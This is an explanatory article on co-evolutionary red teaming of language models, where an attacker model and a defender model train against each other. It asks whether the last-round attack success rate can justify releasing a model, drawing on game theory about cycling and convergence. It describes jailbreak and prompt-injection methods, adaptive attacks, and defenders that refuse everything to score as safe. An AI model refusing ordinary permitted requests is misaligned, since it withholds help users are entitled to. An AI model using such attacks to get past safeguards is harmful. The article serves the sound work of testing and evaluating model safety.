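# Can the last round of co-evolving red teaming decide whether an AI model is released?

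## What is co-evolutionary red teaming, and what could a release decision take from it?

Red teaming is the practice of testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail. When the system is a large language model, the red team writes inputs meant to draw out behaviour that the developer has ruled out. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help it should refuse. A prompt injection is text planted in something the model reads, such as an email or a web page, that makes the model follow an outsider's instructions. People did this work by hand at first, and many still do. In co-evolutionary red teaming a model does it. The developer trains one model, the attacker, to write attacks and another, the defender, to withstand them, and each learns from what the other currently does. (The defender may also be a guardrail, a separate filter placed around a model.)

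This kind of training produces a running score of how often the newest attacker gets past the newest defender. The last-round result is that score when training stops. It is recent, takes the developer almost no extra work to get, and is low after a run that went well. Whether it can support a decision to release the model depends on what it measures, which is easiest to see by looking at a single round.

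### One round

In *MART*, Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023) describe a loop whose parts recur in later work. They built the attacker and defender from the same 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model, which they had tuned to follow instructions but given little safety training. They wrote about 2,400 adversarial prompts by hand, kept roughly 700 for testing and used the rest to get the attacker started.

In each round, the attacker receives prompts that worked in the previous round and writes similar ones. The defender answers them. Two reward models, trained to score text roughly as people would, then grade every answer, one for safety and the other for helpfulness. If an answer's safety score falls below a set threshold, the prompt counts as a successful attack and is added to the attacker's next training set. If an answer scores well on both safety and helpfulness, it is added to the defender's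 next training set. The attacker and defender then train on these sets, and the next round starts.

The judge is whatever decides whether an attack has succeeded. Here it is a reward model, but in other setups it is a person, a classifier or a few lines of code. A round is one such cycle, whether it updates the attacker, the defender or both in turn. Copies of each model saved along the way are called checkpoints. A developer who keeps them can later run every saved attacker against every saved defender, and the resulting table of success rates is called a cross-play matrix.

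### From human testers to self-play

In the oldest form of red teaming, people attack a model and the developer then patches it. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) describe how Anthropic did this in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, and they released 38,961 of the resulting attacks for others to study. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* that separate phases of attack and repair work badly for both sides, because the attacks fit a model that the developer has since changed and the defender is always catching up.

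In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez, Huang and colleagues at DeepMind had by then replaced the human writers with a language model. It wrote questions for a 280-billion-parameter chatbot, and a classifier picked out the offensive replies. Without any special training, the attacker wrote half a million questions, of which 3.7% (18,444) drew an offensive reply. Reinforcement learning that rewarded the attacker for provoking offensive replies raised the share above 40%, but 78% of the questions then contained the same word. This narrowing of an attacker's output to a few kinds of attack is attacker collapse. In the experiments of *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), training both the attacker and the defender with GRPO, a newer reinforcement-learning algorithm, also tended to reduce the variety of attacks.

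The chatbot in the DeepMind experiment stood still while the attacker learned. Perez and colleagues suggested, as future work, training the two models jointly, on the pattern of generative adversarial networks (a pair of networks in which one produces imitations and the other learns to spot them). MART took up the idea in alternating form. Over four rounds Ge and colleagues tracked how often the defender gave an unsafe answer, both to the attacker's newest prompts and to the hand-written test prompts, which stayed the same throughout:

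| Round | Unsafe answers to the newest attacks | Unsafe answers to the fixed test prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.74% | 15.43% |
| 2 | 31.89% | 10.11% |
| 3 | 20.33% | 5.85% |
| 4 | 10.21% | 4.79% |

Between rounds 1 and 2 the defender improved on the fixed prompts, but the newest attacks succeeded slightly more often, presumably because the attacker had also improved. By round 4 the defender's failure rate on one of these two sets of prompts was about twice its rate on the other. The measured rate also depended on the judge. On the fixed prompts, human annotators marked 8.0% of the final model's answers as unsafe, while the reward model marked 4.8%. The same reward model's scores had been used to select the defender's training data.

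Ge and colleagues stopped at round 4 because so few attacks were succeeding that they found it hard to gather enough training data for another round, and they judged the model reasonably safe. They supposed that further gains would need red teaming from outside the loop. Stopping for lack of data from this attacker doesn't show that there were no better attacks to find, and neither does the 10.21%.

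In much of the work from 2025 and 2026, the attacker and defender both update during play instead of taking turns, so "the last round" is only the point at which someone stopped the run. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) treats safety training as an online game between two language models. Liu and colleagues have a single model play both roles. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI attacker that trains against a population of defenders, and in *TriPlay-RL* (2026) the judge learns as well. Other work still alternates. In *Co-Evolutionary Multi-Modal Alignment via Structured Adversarial Evolution* (2026), for example, a population of attack prompts evolves, and each round the defender trains on the successful ones mixed with harmless data.

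### What the success rate counts

An attack success rate is the share of attacks, or of attack goals, that succeed with a given number of attempts and a given judge. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that the name is misleading because the figure usually counts goals rather than attacks. A goal might be getting a model's help with a phishing site, and an attacker may have one try at it or several hundred.

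The measured success rate depends heavily on the number of tries. If a single attempt has a 1% chance of meeting a goal, there is about a 98% chance that at least one of 392 independent attempts will meet it. One study that Chouldechova and colleagues examined used 392 responses per prompt. In their own experiment, they gave Llama 2 7B, an older open model, 160 supposedly harmful prompts 50 times each, with the randomness of its answers turned up and no attack technique. For 83% of the prompts, the judge counted at least one reply as a success. An earlier study, with a somewhat different judge, had reported 31% for a single try.

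### Why the last-round result is a lower bound

Write u(a, d) for the success rate of attacker a against defender d, with goals, attempts and judge held fixed. Let A be the set of attackers that the developer has decided to guard against, for example anyone with ordinary access to the product and a thousand queries to spend. For one frozen defender d, the best response is the attacker in A that succeeds most often. Its success rate is the worst-case success:

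W(d) = the maximum of u(a, d) over all attackers a in A.

Suppose training stops after round n, with attacker aₙ and defender dₙ. The last-round result is u(aₙ, dₙ). The attacker aₙ is one member of A, and the maximum over a set cannot be smaller than the value at one of its members, so

u(aₙ, dₙ) ≤ W(dₙ).

The two sides are equal only if aₙ happens to be a best response to dₙ. Suppose A contains only three attackers, with success rates of 4%, 11% and 30% against the final defender. If training produced the 4% attacker, the developer measures a 4% success rate even though another attacker in A succeeds 30% of the time. The developer cannot estimate the size of that gap from the 4% result.

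The last-round result can therefore show that a defender has failed, but not that it has passed. If a developer will tolerate 5% and the result is 20%, the defender has failed, because the worst case is at least that bad. If the result is 2%, the worst case could still be above 5%.

The inequality applies to the exact rate. A measured rate can exceed the true worst case by chance in a small sample, or because the judge counts harmless replies as harmful. The inequality also assumes that aₙ belongs to A. Perez and colleagues list advantages a developer's own red team has over outsiders, including freedom from rate limits and access to the model's internals. An attacker that relied on these advantages may do better than anyone the developer set out to guard against, in which case its score would not be a lower bound on the worst case.

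The gap closes at an equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by changing alone. The attacker is then a best response to the defender, meaning that no other attacker does better against it, so the last-round result equals W(d). Training may not reach an equilibrium. It can instead cycle, with the defender losing an old defence once the matching attack has dropped out of use, so that the old weakness reopens. The latest round can have a low score even when training is cycling.

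### What a release signal has to do

A release decision needs a figure measured on the release candidate, which is the exact model, together with its safeguards, that the developer has frozen for testing. Co-evolution makes it easy to test something else by accident. Each round of the MART loop attacks the defender and then retrains it, so the final model is one update newer than the last one attacked, and the developer has to run the attacker once more to get a figure for it. A model's measured failure rate also can't be assumed to hold for the product built on it. Palia, Gully and Brooks (2026) observe in *The Illusion of Evaluation* that tools, permissions and access controls can cause failures that a test of the bare model misses, or can stop a model's failure from doing harm.

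The figure also has to predict how well later attackers will do. These people took no part in the training and can study the released model for as long as they like. Some will use static attacks, which are fixed in advance. The more dangerous ones will use adaptive attacks, which they revise according to how the defender responds. A developer can imitate them with a fresh attacker, meaning one that the developer trains or recruits only after freezing the defender. The last-round attacker is adaptive but not fresh, because the defender has already trained against it. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, states the general requirement that success on a test must extend beyond the particular stimuli in it, so that passing reflects a property of the model and not practice at passing. Kaur adds that a harm rate is never a property of the model alone, because it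 changes with the way of eliciting harm, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling, even when the model stays the same. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives similar grounds for caution about red teaming generally, since results vary with the make-up of the team, its instructions and the number of attack rounds.

A release threshold such as "no more than 5%" is meaningless unless someone specifies the attacker's goals, the number of attempts and who judges the results, and the score under review must be measured the same way. Co-evolution makes this harder because the attacker used to measure the defender changes every round. If the score falls from 20% to 10%, the defender may have become stronger or the attacker weaker, and the two scores alone are not enough to tell which.

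### Finding faults and certifying their absence

Co-evolution can be a good way to improve a model even if it is a poor way to certify one. In the MART study, the model answered 31.38% of a fixed set of prompts unsafely before any rounds and 4.79% after four rounds, which is decent evidence of improvement. According to MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red*, OpenAI likewise uses its attacker to find weak spots it can patch before release, though people still find attacks that the attacker misses.

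Red teaming needs only one success to show that a model has a fault. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of red teaming an "existence proof", and it doesn't require an estimate of how often the fault occurs. Palia and colleagues give the example of a model that once provides usable help towards a chemical weapon. That single verified case may justify restricting access, however rarely it would recur.

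Certifying a model, by contrast, means using attacks that failed to support a claim about attacks that nobody tried. Perez and colleagues point out that an adversary needs only one attack to work, while the developer has to withstand all of them. They expressly presented their own method as a way to find many failures, not every one. According to Kaur, a failed attack is evidence of safety only to the extent that the same attack would have succeeded more often against an unsafe model. A collapsed attacker provides little such evidence, because it will fail against any defender that has learned to block its one kind of attack, even if that defender lets other kinds through. Kaur still argues that for common kinds of harm, a clean result on a few hundred prompts can be quite strong evidence.

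### The defender that refuses everything

If attack success is the only measure, a model that refuses every request scores perfectly, though nobody wants such a model. It gives no harmful help, so u(a, d) is zero for every attacker, the worst case is also zero, and the model would pass any threshold a developer set. It also satisfies the definition of an equilibrium, since no attacker can raise the rate and no defender can lower it.

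Training runs therefore include some reward for being useful. Ge and colleagues left out of the defender's training data a flat refusal that had scored 0.91 for safety but only 0.27 for helpfulness. Liu and colleagues have the attacker disguise harmless requests as harmful ones, and penalize the defender for refusing them. These measures reduce the problem but don't remove it, since the helpfulness of Ge and colleagues' MART model still fell by 3% to 4% between the first round and the fourth.

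The choice of test prompts can hide a loss of usefulness. In a published set of 160 "harmful" prompts, Chouldechova and colleagues found a request for tips on using adult dating apps, which no reasonable reading of the providers' policies forbids. A model that refuses this request scores as safer but has only become less useful. A developer who sets a maximum for attack success therefore also needs a minimum for usefulness, and has to measure both on the same frozen release candidate, because a later round of training can improve one and worsen the other.

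## Do an attacker and a defender that learn from each other settle down?

The last-round result equals the worst-case success if training ends at an equilibrium. In general, training does not tend to end at one, and a small example with invented numbers shows why.

### Three attacks and three defences

Suppose there are three kinds of attack, A, B and C, and the developer can harden a defender against any one of them. Hardening it against one kind leaves it vulnerable to the other two, to different degrees. The table shows the share of attempts that succeed.

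| | Defender hardened against A | Defender hardened against B | Defender hardened against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 5% | 60% | 30% |
| Attack B | 30% | 5% | 60% |
| Attack C | 60% | 30% | 5% |

The defender starts out hardened against A. The attacker's best response is C, which succeeds 60% of the time. The developer hardens the defender against C, and C drops to 5%, but B now succeeds 60% of the time, so the attacker switches to B. The developer hardens against B, the attacker switches to A, and the developer hardens against A. After three rounds both sides are back where they started, and nothing in the process prevents the cycle from repeating.

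A developer who stops just after updating the defender and tests it against the current attacker measures a 5% attack success rate. Stopping half a round later, after the attacker has updated, gives 60%. The worst-case rate is always 60%, because each of the three defenders has one attack that beats it that often. Although every round ends with a measured rate of 5%, thirty rounds of this training produce a model no safer than three rounds do.

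The game does have an equilibrium, but only when both sides choose at random. If the developer picks one of the three defenders at random for each attempt, every attack succeeds (5 + 60 + 30)/3 = 31.7% of the time. If the attacker also picks at random, every defender does equally well, so neither side gains by changing. Picking defenders at random would cut the worst-case success rate for a single attempt from 60% to 31.7%. The process above never reaches this equilibrium because each update switches entirely to one defender.

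### The same problem in small steps

Real training changes a model gradually, and smaller steps might help the two sides settle down. The standard test case has two numbers: the defender controls x and the attacker controls y. The attacker's payoff is xy, which the attacker tries to increase and the defender tries to decrease. Here x can represent how far the defender neglects one kind of attack to guard against another, and y how far the attacker favours the first kind over the second. The attacker gains when it favours whichever kind the defender neglects. The equilibrium is x = 0, y = 0.

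The slope of xy is y in the x direction and x in the y direction. If both sides take a gradient step of size η at the same moment, the new values are

x′ = x − ηy and y′ = y + ηx.

Squaring and adding gives the new squared distance from equilibrium. The cross terms cancel, leaving

x′² + y′² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²).

Every step therefore multiplies the distance by √(1 + η²), which is more than 1 for any step size η. With η = 0.1, a hundred steps multiply it by 1.01⁵⁰, or about 1.64. Smaller steps only slow the drift outwards.

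Red teaming in rounds is closer to the case where the two sides take turns. The defender moves first, and the attacker responds to the defender's new position:

x′ = x − ηy and y′ = y + ηx′.

Now the quantity x² + y² − ηxy never changes. To see this, rewrite the second update as y′ − ηx′ = y. Multiplying by y′ gives y′² − ηx′y′ = yy′ = y² + ηx′y. The first update says x′ + ηy = x, so x′² + ηx′y = xx′ = x² − ηxy. Adding the two results gives

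x′² + y′² − ηx′y′ = x² + y² − ηxy.

The pair therefore stays on an ellipse around the equilibrium. Starting from x = 1, y = 0 with η = 0.1, it goes round about once every 63 steps, and its distance from the equilibrium stays within 3% of 1. Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019), in *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent*, prove the general version for any payoff matrix, provided that the strategies have no limits on their size and the steps are not too large. From almost every starting point, the pair comes back arbitrarily close to that point infinitely often. They note that taking turns is common in training neural networks because it saves memory.

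The payoff is a poor guide to where the pair is on its circuit, because it passes through 0, its equilibrium value, four times each lap. At x = 1, y = 0, for example, the payoff is 0, yet an attacker who moved to y = 1 would get 1.

### Theorems about cycling

These examples belong to a large class of learning methods called "follow the regularised leader", in which each player favours whatever would have scored best so far, with a penalty that keeps it from relying too heavily on one strategy. Gradient descent and the multiplicative weights method described below are special cases.

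Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, study two such players in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss. They assume that time runs continuously and that the game has an equilibrium in which each player uses every strategy with positive probability. Under these assumptions, almost every path is recurrent, meaning that it keeps returning close to where it started, whichever penalty each player uses. The three-attack game meets the equilibrium condition, since its equilibrium gives each attack and each defence a probability of one third.

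The proof combines two facts. First, the flow preserves volume when one tracks the players' accumulated payoffs, so a region of starting points can't shrink to a single end point. Second, a kind of distance from the equilibrium stays constant along each path, so the path can neither move away from the equilibrium nor converge to it. The distance stays constant because its rate of change is the sum of what the two players gain relative to playing their equilibrium strategies, and in a zero-sum game with an equilibrium of this kind the two gains cancel exactly.

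Mertikopoulos and colleagues also cover games whose equilibria leave some strategies unused. In these games, the players eventually drop those strategies but keep shifting among the rest. The process converges only if the game has a single equilibrium in which each side plays one fixed strategy, a condition they call "a fairly restrictive requirement". The players' average strategies over time do approach equilibrium in these games, but a developer releases a particular checkpoint rather than the average.

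Real training happens in discrete steps, which makes it harder for the attacker and defender to settle down. Under multiplicative weights, a player multiplies the probability of each strategy by a factor that grows with its payoff, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey and Piliouras, 2018) shows that if a game has a fully mixed equilibrium, two such players move away from it and towards the boundary, where some strategies have almost no probability left. This still happens if the players use different step sizes, shrink their steps over time, or use different learning rules of the same family. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion for players who learn from randomly sampled play, as language models do. Once the strategies leave a given region around a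 fully mixed equilibrium, the expected time until they return is infinite.

An attacker near the boundary has almost stopped using some of its attacks. While it stays there, a defender that learns only from current attacks gets little training signal to maintain its defenses against those.

### Methods that do settle

Fairly small changes to the learning rule can make the final strategies converge. Researchers call this last-iterate convergence, to distinguish it from convergence of the average strategies.

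Optimistic methods use the previous gradient to anticipate the next one. In the two-number game, each player steps along twice the current gradient minus the previous one:

x′ = x − 2ηy + ηy₋₁ and y′ = y + 2ηx − ηx₋₁,

where the subscript −1 marks the value one step earlier. The correction turns the outward drift into a slow inward spiral. Daskalakis and Panageas (2018), in *Last-Iterate Convergence*, prove that the optimistic form of multiplicative weights reaches the equilibrium of a zero-sum matrix game. They assume a fixed matrix, a unique equilibrium and a sufficiently small step size, with both players starting from uniform probabilities. Uniqueness is a mild condition, since a matrix with randomly drawn entries satisfies it with probability one. The step size is more of a problem, because it depends on the matrix and the theorem doesn't tell the user how small it has to be.

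Regularised methods pull each player towards a fixed reference strategy. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria, and Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, call the reference a magnet. At each step a player maximises

expected payoff − α × (distance from the magnet) − (1/η) × (distance from its current strategy).

α sets the strength of the pull. Language-model training often includes a similar penalty for straying from a reference model, so this result looks closer to practice than most. Under the paper's assumptions, which include a limit on the step size, each step divides a measure of distance from the solution by at least 1 + ηα. With α = 0 the guarantee disappears, and the basic gradient version of the method diverges or cycles again.

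The two-number game shows the effect of each method. All runs start at x = 1, y = 0 with η = 0.1. The regularised run also uses α = 0.1 and a magnet at zero.

| Learning rule | Distance from equilibrium after 100 steps |
|---|---|
| Simultaneous gradient steps | 1.64 |
| Alternating gradient steps | between 0.97 and 1.03 |
| Optimistic steps | 0.61 |
| Regularised steps | 0.61 |

In this example the magnet is exactly at the equilibrium. Usually it isn't, and the method converges to a compromise between the two. *NashDreamer* (2026), which uses the method with a fixed magnet, points out that a best-responding opponent can still exploit the resulting strategy, however long training lasts. Moving the magnet or gradually weakening its pull might fix this, but according to the paper, neither has a known convergence proof. A red-teaming run could therefore settle completely and still leave a gap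 between the last-round result and the worst case.

In *Last-Iterate Convergence of Optimistic Multiplicative Weight Update*, Orabona (2026) extends the convergence guarantee for this method beyond matrix games to smooth payoffs that are convex for the minimising player and concave for the maximising one, and no longer requires a unique equilibrium. But he also cites an earlier proof that convergence can be arbitrarily slow, even in simple matrix games. He adds that optimistic gradient descent slows down because it is nearing a solution, whereas the multiplicative version may slow down only because it is close to the boundary of the strategy set. A flat training curve is therefore weak evidence that the attacker and defender have reached an equilibrium.

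How fast the last strategy can converge depends on what the players observe. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) shows how to turn the average strategies of one learning process into the last strategies of another. With this method, the last strategy's error falls roughly in proportion to 1/T over T rounds if players see how every available action would have done. If they see only the payoff of the action they took, the last strategy's error can't be guaranteed to fall faster than T^(−1/4), while the average can achieve T^(−1/2), according to *The Harder Path* (2026). Leaving constants aside, cutting the error to a tenth takes 100 times as many rounds for the average and at least 10,000 times as many for the last strategy.

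This gap arises because, in some games, a player using its best mixed strategy makes all of the opponent's actions equally good, so the opponent can't learn from its results which action to prefer. This also applies to red teaming. In the three-attack game, every attack succeeds 31.7% of the time against the even mixture of defenders. As the defender approaches that mixture, the differences in success rate that the attacker learns from shrink towards zero.

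A developer runs both the attacker and the defender, so it can show each what the other did. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026) finds that players who can see their opponent's actions can bring their last strategies to equilibrium at a rate of T^(−1/2), faster than players who can't. However, *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026) notes that the best attainable rate isn't fully understood even for the simplest zero-sum games.

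### Why the theorems don't reach language models

None of these convergence results covers a large attacker and a large defender trained the way developers train them. The most basic obstacle is the shape of the payoff function. In a matrix game, each player adjusts a list of probabilities, and the payoff is linear in each list. Training a language model adjusts billions of weights, and nobody has reason to think that attack success is convex in the defender's weights and concave in the attacker's. Without that shape, training can settle at a point where no small change helps the attacker but a large one would, so the attacker stops improving without being a best response to the defender. Averaging past strategies is also harder, because averaging two networks' weights does not generally average their behaviour.

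The game is also rarely zero-sum, because defenders train for helpfulness as well as safety, and helpfulness is no loss to the attacker.

Most of the theorems also assume that the payoffs stay the same. They can change in TriPlay-RL, where the judge learns along with the attacker and defender, and in other systems, where new prompts enter the data between rounds. *Last-iterate Convergence Separation between Extra-gradient and Optimism in Constrained Periodic Games* (2024) shows that changing payoffs can break a convergence guarantee even when the equilibrium stays fixed. In a game it constructs with periodically varying payoffs, optimistic multiplicative weights fails to converge to the equilibrium, although it converges when payoffs are fixed. Extra-gradient, a related method that takes a trial step before the real one, does converge. A judge that keeps changing its standards may well move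 the equilibrium too, which makes convergence harder.

The theorems of Daskalakis and Panageas and of Orabona describe what happens as the number of rounds grows without bound, but Ge and colleagues ran four rounds. Even if every other assumption held, we could not conclude anything useful about round 4 from these theorems.

Experiments fill only a little of the gap. Sokota and colleagues tested their method on payoff matrices of up to 50 by 50 and on small versions of poker and other games. Their deep-learning tests used a 3 × 3 board game with hidden moves and a form of noughts and crosses in which players can't see each other's marks. In both, training reduced the estimated amount an opponent could gain by playing the best response. The results are encouraging, but these games are tiny and have fixed rules and a clear winner.

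The negative theorems also assume a fixed game and simple strategies, so they don't prove that language models cycle. They do show that two competent learners need not reach an equilibrium just because both keep improving against each other.

### What evolutionary computation learned

Researchers who evolve computer programs by competition met these problems long before language models existed. They breed two populations, such as predators and prey or problems and solvers, and judge each individual by how well it does against the other population. In *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, Watson and Pollack (2001) reduced this setup to three games played with numbers and still produced oscillation. They distinguish a player's perceived performance, which depends on its current opponents, from its performance on an external measure. In the three-attack game, the perceived performance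 is 5% and the external performance is 60%.

Cycling is one of several known failures in this field. Another is disengagement, where one side gets so far ahead that every contest ends the same way. The weaker side then can't tell which of its variants are slightly better, and both sides stop learning. Ge and colleagues saw something like this and ended their run because too few attacks were succeeding to train on.

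Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, describe the same effect using the Elo model from chess, in which the chance of winning depends on the difference between two players' skill ratings:

P(win) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × difference in skill)),

where k is a positive constant. The slope of this curve, which is what a gradient method learns from, is k × P × (1 − P). If attack success followed the same curve, an attacker that succeeded 1% of the time would get a signal about 25 times weaker than one that succeeded half the time. Its low score would partly reflect the difficulty of learning from so few successes.

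The failure most relevant to a defender is over-specialisation, in which a population adapts to the quirks of its current opponents and becomes fragile against any others. This can happen in the three-attack game even when a better defender is available. Suppose the developer could also train an all-round defender, against which each of the three attacks succeeds 8% of the time, by far the lowest worst case of any available defender. When the attacker is using only A, that attack succeeds just 5% of the time against the defender hardened against it. A developer who trains for the lowest success rate against the current attacker will therefore pick the specialist every time, and will keep cycling between specialists instead of settling on the all-round defender.

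Training against a mixture of old and new attacks removes this trap. Against an even mixture of A, B and C, each specialist lets through 31.7% of attacks and the all-round defender lets through 8%. Balduzzi and colleagues tested methods that keep a population of earlier players and train each new one against a weighted mixture of them. In two games about dividing limited resources between contests, these methods greatly outperformed ordinary self-play, in which each new player trains only against the latest one. GPT-Red takes a related precaution by training the attacker against a population of defenders.

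Two populations can also settle into a state where neither improves, although both are still weak. So even clear evidence that training has settled would not show that either one is strong.

### When later checkpoints really are better

In many games, improvement lasts. A chess program that beats last month's version usually also beats the version from the month before. Balduzzi and colleagues call a game transitive if each player has a single skill rating and results depend only on the difference between ratings. They call a game cyclic if every player's losses to some opponents exactly balance its wins against others. They prove that any symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part, and observe that few games are purely one or the other. Self-play relies on the assumption that a player that beats its latest opponent also beats all earlier ones. This is roughly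 true in chess and Go, where self-play has worked very well.

Their theorem doesn't apply directly to red teaming, because attackers and defenders have different roles. It can apply when one model plays both roles, as in Liu and colleagues' work. The game is then symmetric if we score checkpoint v against checkpoint w by v's success in attacking w minus w's success in attacking v.

For separate attackers and defenders, a cross-play matrix allows a similar check. Here is an invented one for a mostly transitive run:

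| | Defender 1 | Defender 2 | Defender 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker 1 | 40% | 25% | 10% |
| Attacker 2 | 45% | 30% | 15% |
| Attacker 3 | 50% | 35% | 20% |

Each new defender does better than the previous one against every attacker, and each new attacker does better against every defender. The last defender is the best of the three, and the last-round result of 20% is also the highest rate that any saved attacker reaches against it. In a run like this, the latest checkpoint is the right choice, and its score at least correctly summarizes the attacks tried so far. In the three-attack game, by contrast, every attack has the same average result across the defenders, and every defender has the same average result across the attacks. No attack or defender is better overall, so the result depends entirely on which attack is used against which defender.

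The kind of game that language-model red teaming resembles probably depends on what the defender learns. A defender that learns to recognise a harmful purpose should improve against many attacks at once, while one that learns to reject a particular style of wording improves against that style and may get worse against others. In MART, the rate of unsafe answers to the fixed test prompts fell in every round, which suggests that a good part of that defender's improvement was general.

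A cross-play matrix can reveal a cycle among the attackers it contains, but it can't rule out a cycle that runs through an attack nobody has tried. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that a player who seems dominated may belong to a cycle that has been only partly observed. If nobody had thought of attack B in the three-attack game, the strongest known attack would succeed 60% of the time against the defender hardened against A, and only 30% of the time against the defender hardened against C. The second defender would look much safer, but only because the matrix left out B, which succeeds against it 60% of the time.

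## What happens when language models are trained against each other?

Published training runs offer some evidence on whether language models behave like the learners in these games. A run might settle or cycle, or its attacker might narrow to a few kinds of attack. The attacker's success rate during training can fall in all three cases, so it can't be used to distinguish them. Better evidence comes from attacks not used in training, and from matches between attackers and defenders from different runs or saved at different times.

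### One model in both roles

In Self-RedTeam, a system from Liu and colleagues, a single model plays both attacker and defender, with a different instruction for each role. The attacker starts from a seed prompt, which is harmful half the time and harmless the other half, and rewrites it to make it harder to tell whether it is harmful. The defender answers the rewritten prompt. In each role, the model reasons before it writes, and the other role never sees that reasoning. A separate classifier then labels whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful and whether the answer is a refusal. The defender earns reward for harmless answers, for refusing harmful prompts and for answering harmless ones. On each of these counts, the attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's.

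A theorem about a simpler game motivates the design. In that game, a reward model scores each prompt and answer together from −1 to 1. The defender tries to raise the score and the attacker tries to lower it. Unsafe answers score below zero, and a refusal always scores zero. Liu and colleagues prove that if the two reach equilibrium, the defender's answer to every possible prompt scores at least zero, which they count as safe.

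Suppose that at equilibrium the defender's answer to some prompt had a negative expected score. The attacker could send that prompt every time, so its equilibrium strategy must already keep the average score at least that low. But then the defender could do better by refusing every prompt, which scores zero, so the pair was not at equilibrium.

This result is attractive for anyone deciding on a release because it covers prompts that the attacker never tried, but it is weaker than it sounds. "Safe" means rated safe by the reward model. When the defender's answers vary, the score is an average, so a defender could give a useful answer scoring 0.5 nine times out of ten and an unsafe one scoring −1 the tenth time, and still average 0.35. The theorem allows this on prompts that the equilibrium attacker doesn't send. The actual training also differs from the theorem. Its reward has extra terms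 for formatting and for keeping the seed's intent, and it optionally includes some ordinary supervised training to preserve conversational quality. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that reaching an exact equilibrium is hard in practice.

They trained five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. The defender lost often at first, then improved steadily while the attacker's success declined. For comparison, they also trained an attacker alone against a fixed defender, and a defender alone against a fixed set of attacks.

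The attacker trained alone kept succeeding but came to rely mostly on one tactic. When Liu and colleagues sorted its attacks into 35 known tactics, that tactic accounted for 86.3% of them, while no tactic exceeded 30% in self-play.

The results for the defender trained alone are more informative for a release decision. It quickly became almost perfect against its training attacks, but the 14-billion-parameter version still gave harmful answers to 51.4% of a separate set of disguised harmful requests. That rate was 74.2% before training, and 27.2% when the model was instead trained through self-play, against an attacker that kept changing.

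The main version of Self-RedTeam, which includes the supervised training, failed on 37.2% of the same set. It also held up better against attack methods that adapt to the defender. PAIR, which refines a single prompt over repeated tries, succeeded against the 14-billion-parameter model 21.8% of the time before self-play and 10.8% after. The gains were smaller against X-Teaming, in which a planning model steers a whole conversation:

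| Model | X-Teaming success before self-play | X-Teaming success after self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 88% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 76% | 66% |

In Self-RedTeam, the attacker sends only one prompt per game, so the game does not include attacks spread over several turns. Even a perfect equilibrium would not guarantee safety against those attacks.

The decline in the attacker's success would fit a run approaching equilibrium, but also an attacker that had fallen behind.

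### Does sharing weights weaken the attacker?

La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Attacker in the Mirror* that the attacker in Self-RedTeam does fall behind because of the shared weights. They also argue that equilibrium would be less reassuring than the theorem suggests.

La Malfa and colleagues first consider a defender that always refuses. In this game it is at equilibrium with an attacker that sends only prompts on which no answer could score above zero, such as plainly malicious requests, because the defender gains nothing by answering them. They then consider an ideal defender, the oracle, that gives the best possible safe answer to every prompt. The attacker's best strategy against the oracle is also to send only malicious prompts, because the oracle scores above zero on all the others. The average score is therefore zero in both equilibria, and the two defenders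 behave equally safely on the prompts that the attacker sends. They differ only on ordinary requests, which the oracle answers as well as it safely can and the other defender refuses. A developer therefore can't tell from the score, or from the run having converged, which of the two defenders it has produced.

This is right about the simplified game, but Self-RedTeam as built has some protection. Half of its seeds are harmless, the attacker loses reward for changing a seed's character, and the defender loses reward for refusing harmless prompts. A defender facing that mixture would do better by answering some harmless prompts than by refusing everything. In La Malfa and colleagues' own tests, the Self-RedTeam models also remained far from refusing everything. They answered 88.8% to 96.8% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a benchmark for excessive refusal, which was 1.6 to 2.8 percentage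 points below the models they started from.

The argument about shared weights concerns the training updates. Write r for the score of one attack and answer, positive when the defender does well. If both roles update the same weights, the combined update is the average of

r × (∇ log p(answer | attack) − ∇ log p(attack)),

where ∇ log p(text) is the direction in which to move the weights to make that text more likely. When the defender resists an attack, r is positive, so the update makes the good answer more likely and the failed attack less likely. When an attack succeeds, r is negative, so the update makes the attack more likely and the bad answer less likely. La Malfa and colleagues argue that these pressures collide in the shared weights. In their account, the model drifts towards what they call self-consistency: it stops writing attacks that it already resists, but doesn't discover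 stronger ones, and both roles stagnate.

The equation alone doesn't establish this, because a separate attacker would also learn to drop attacks that fail. Sharing a model adds interference, since a training step that improves its answers may also change the attacks it writes. La Malfa and colleagues measure this interference by the inner product of the two roles' gradients, which can be positive or negative. The interference could weaken the attacker, help it or make little difference, so the claim depends on experiments.

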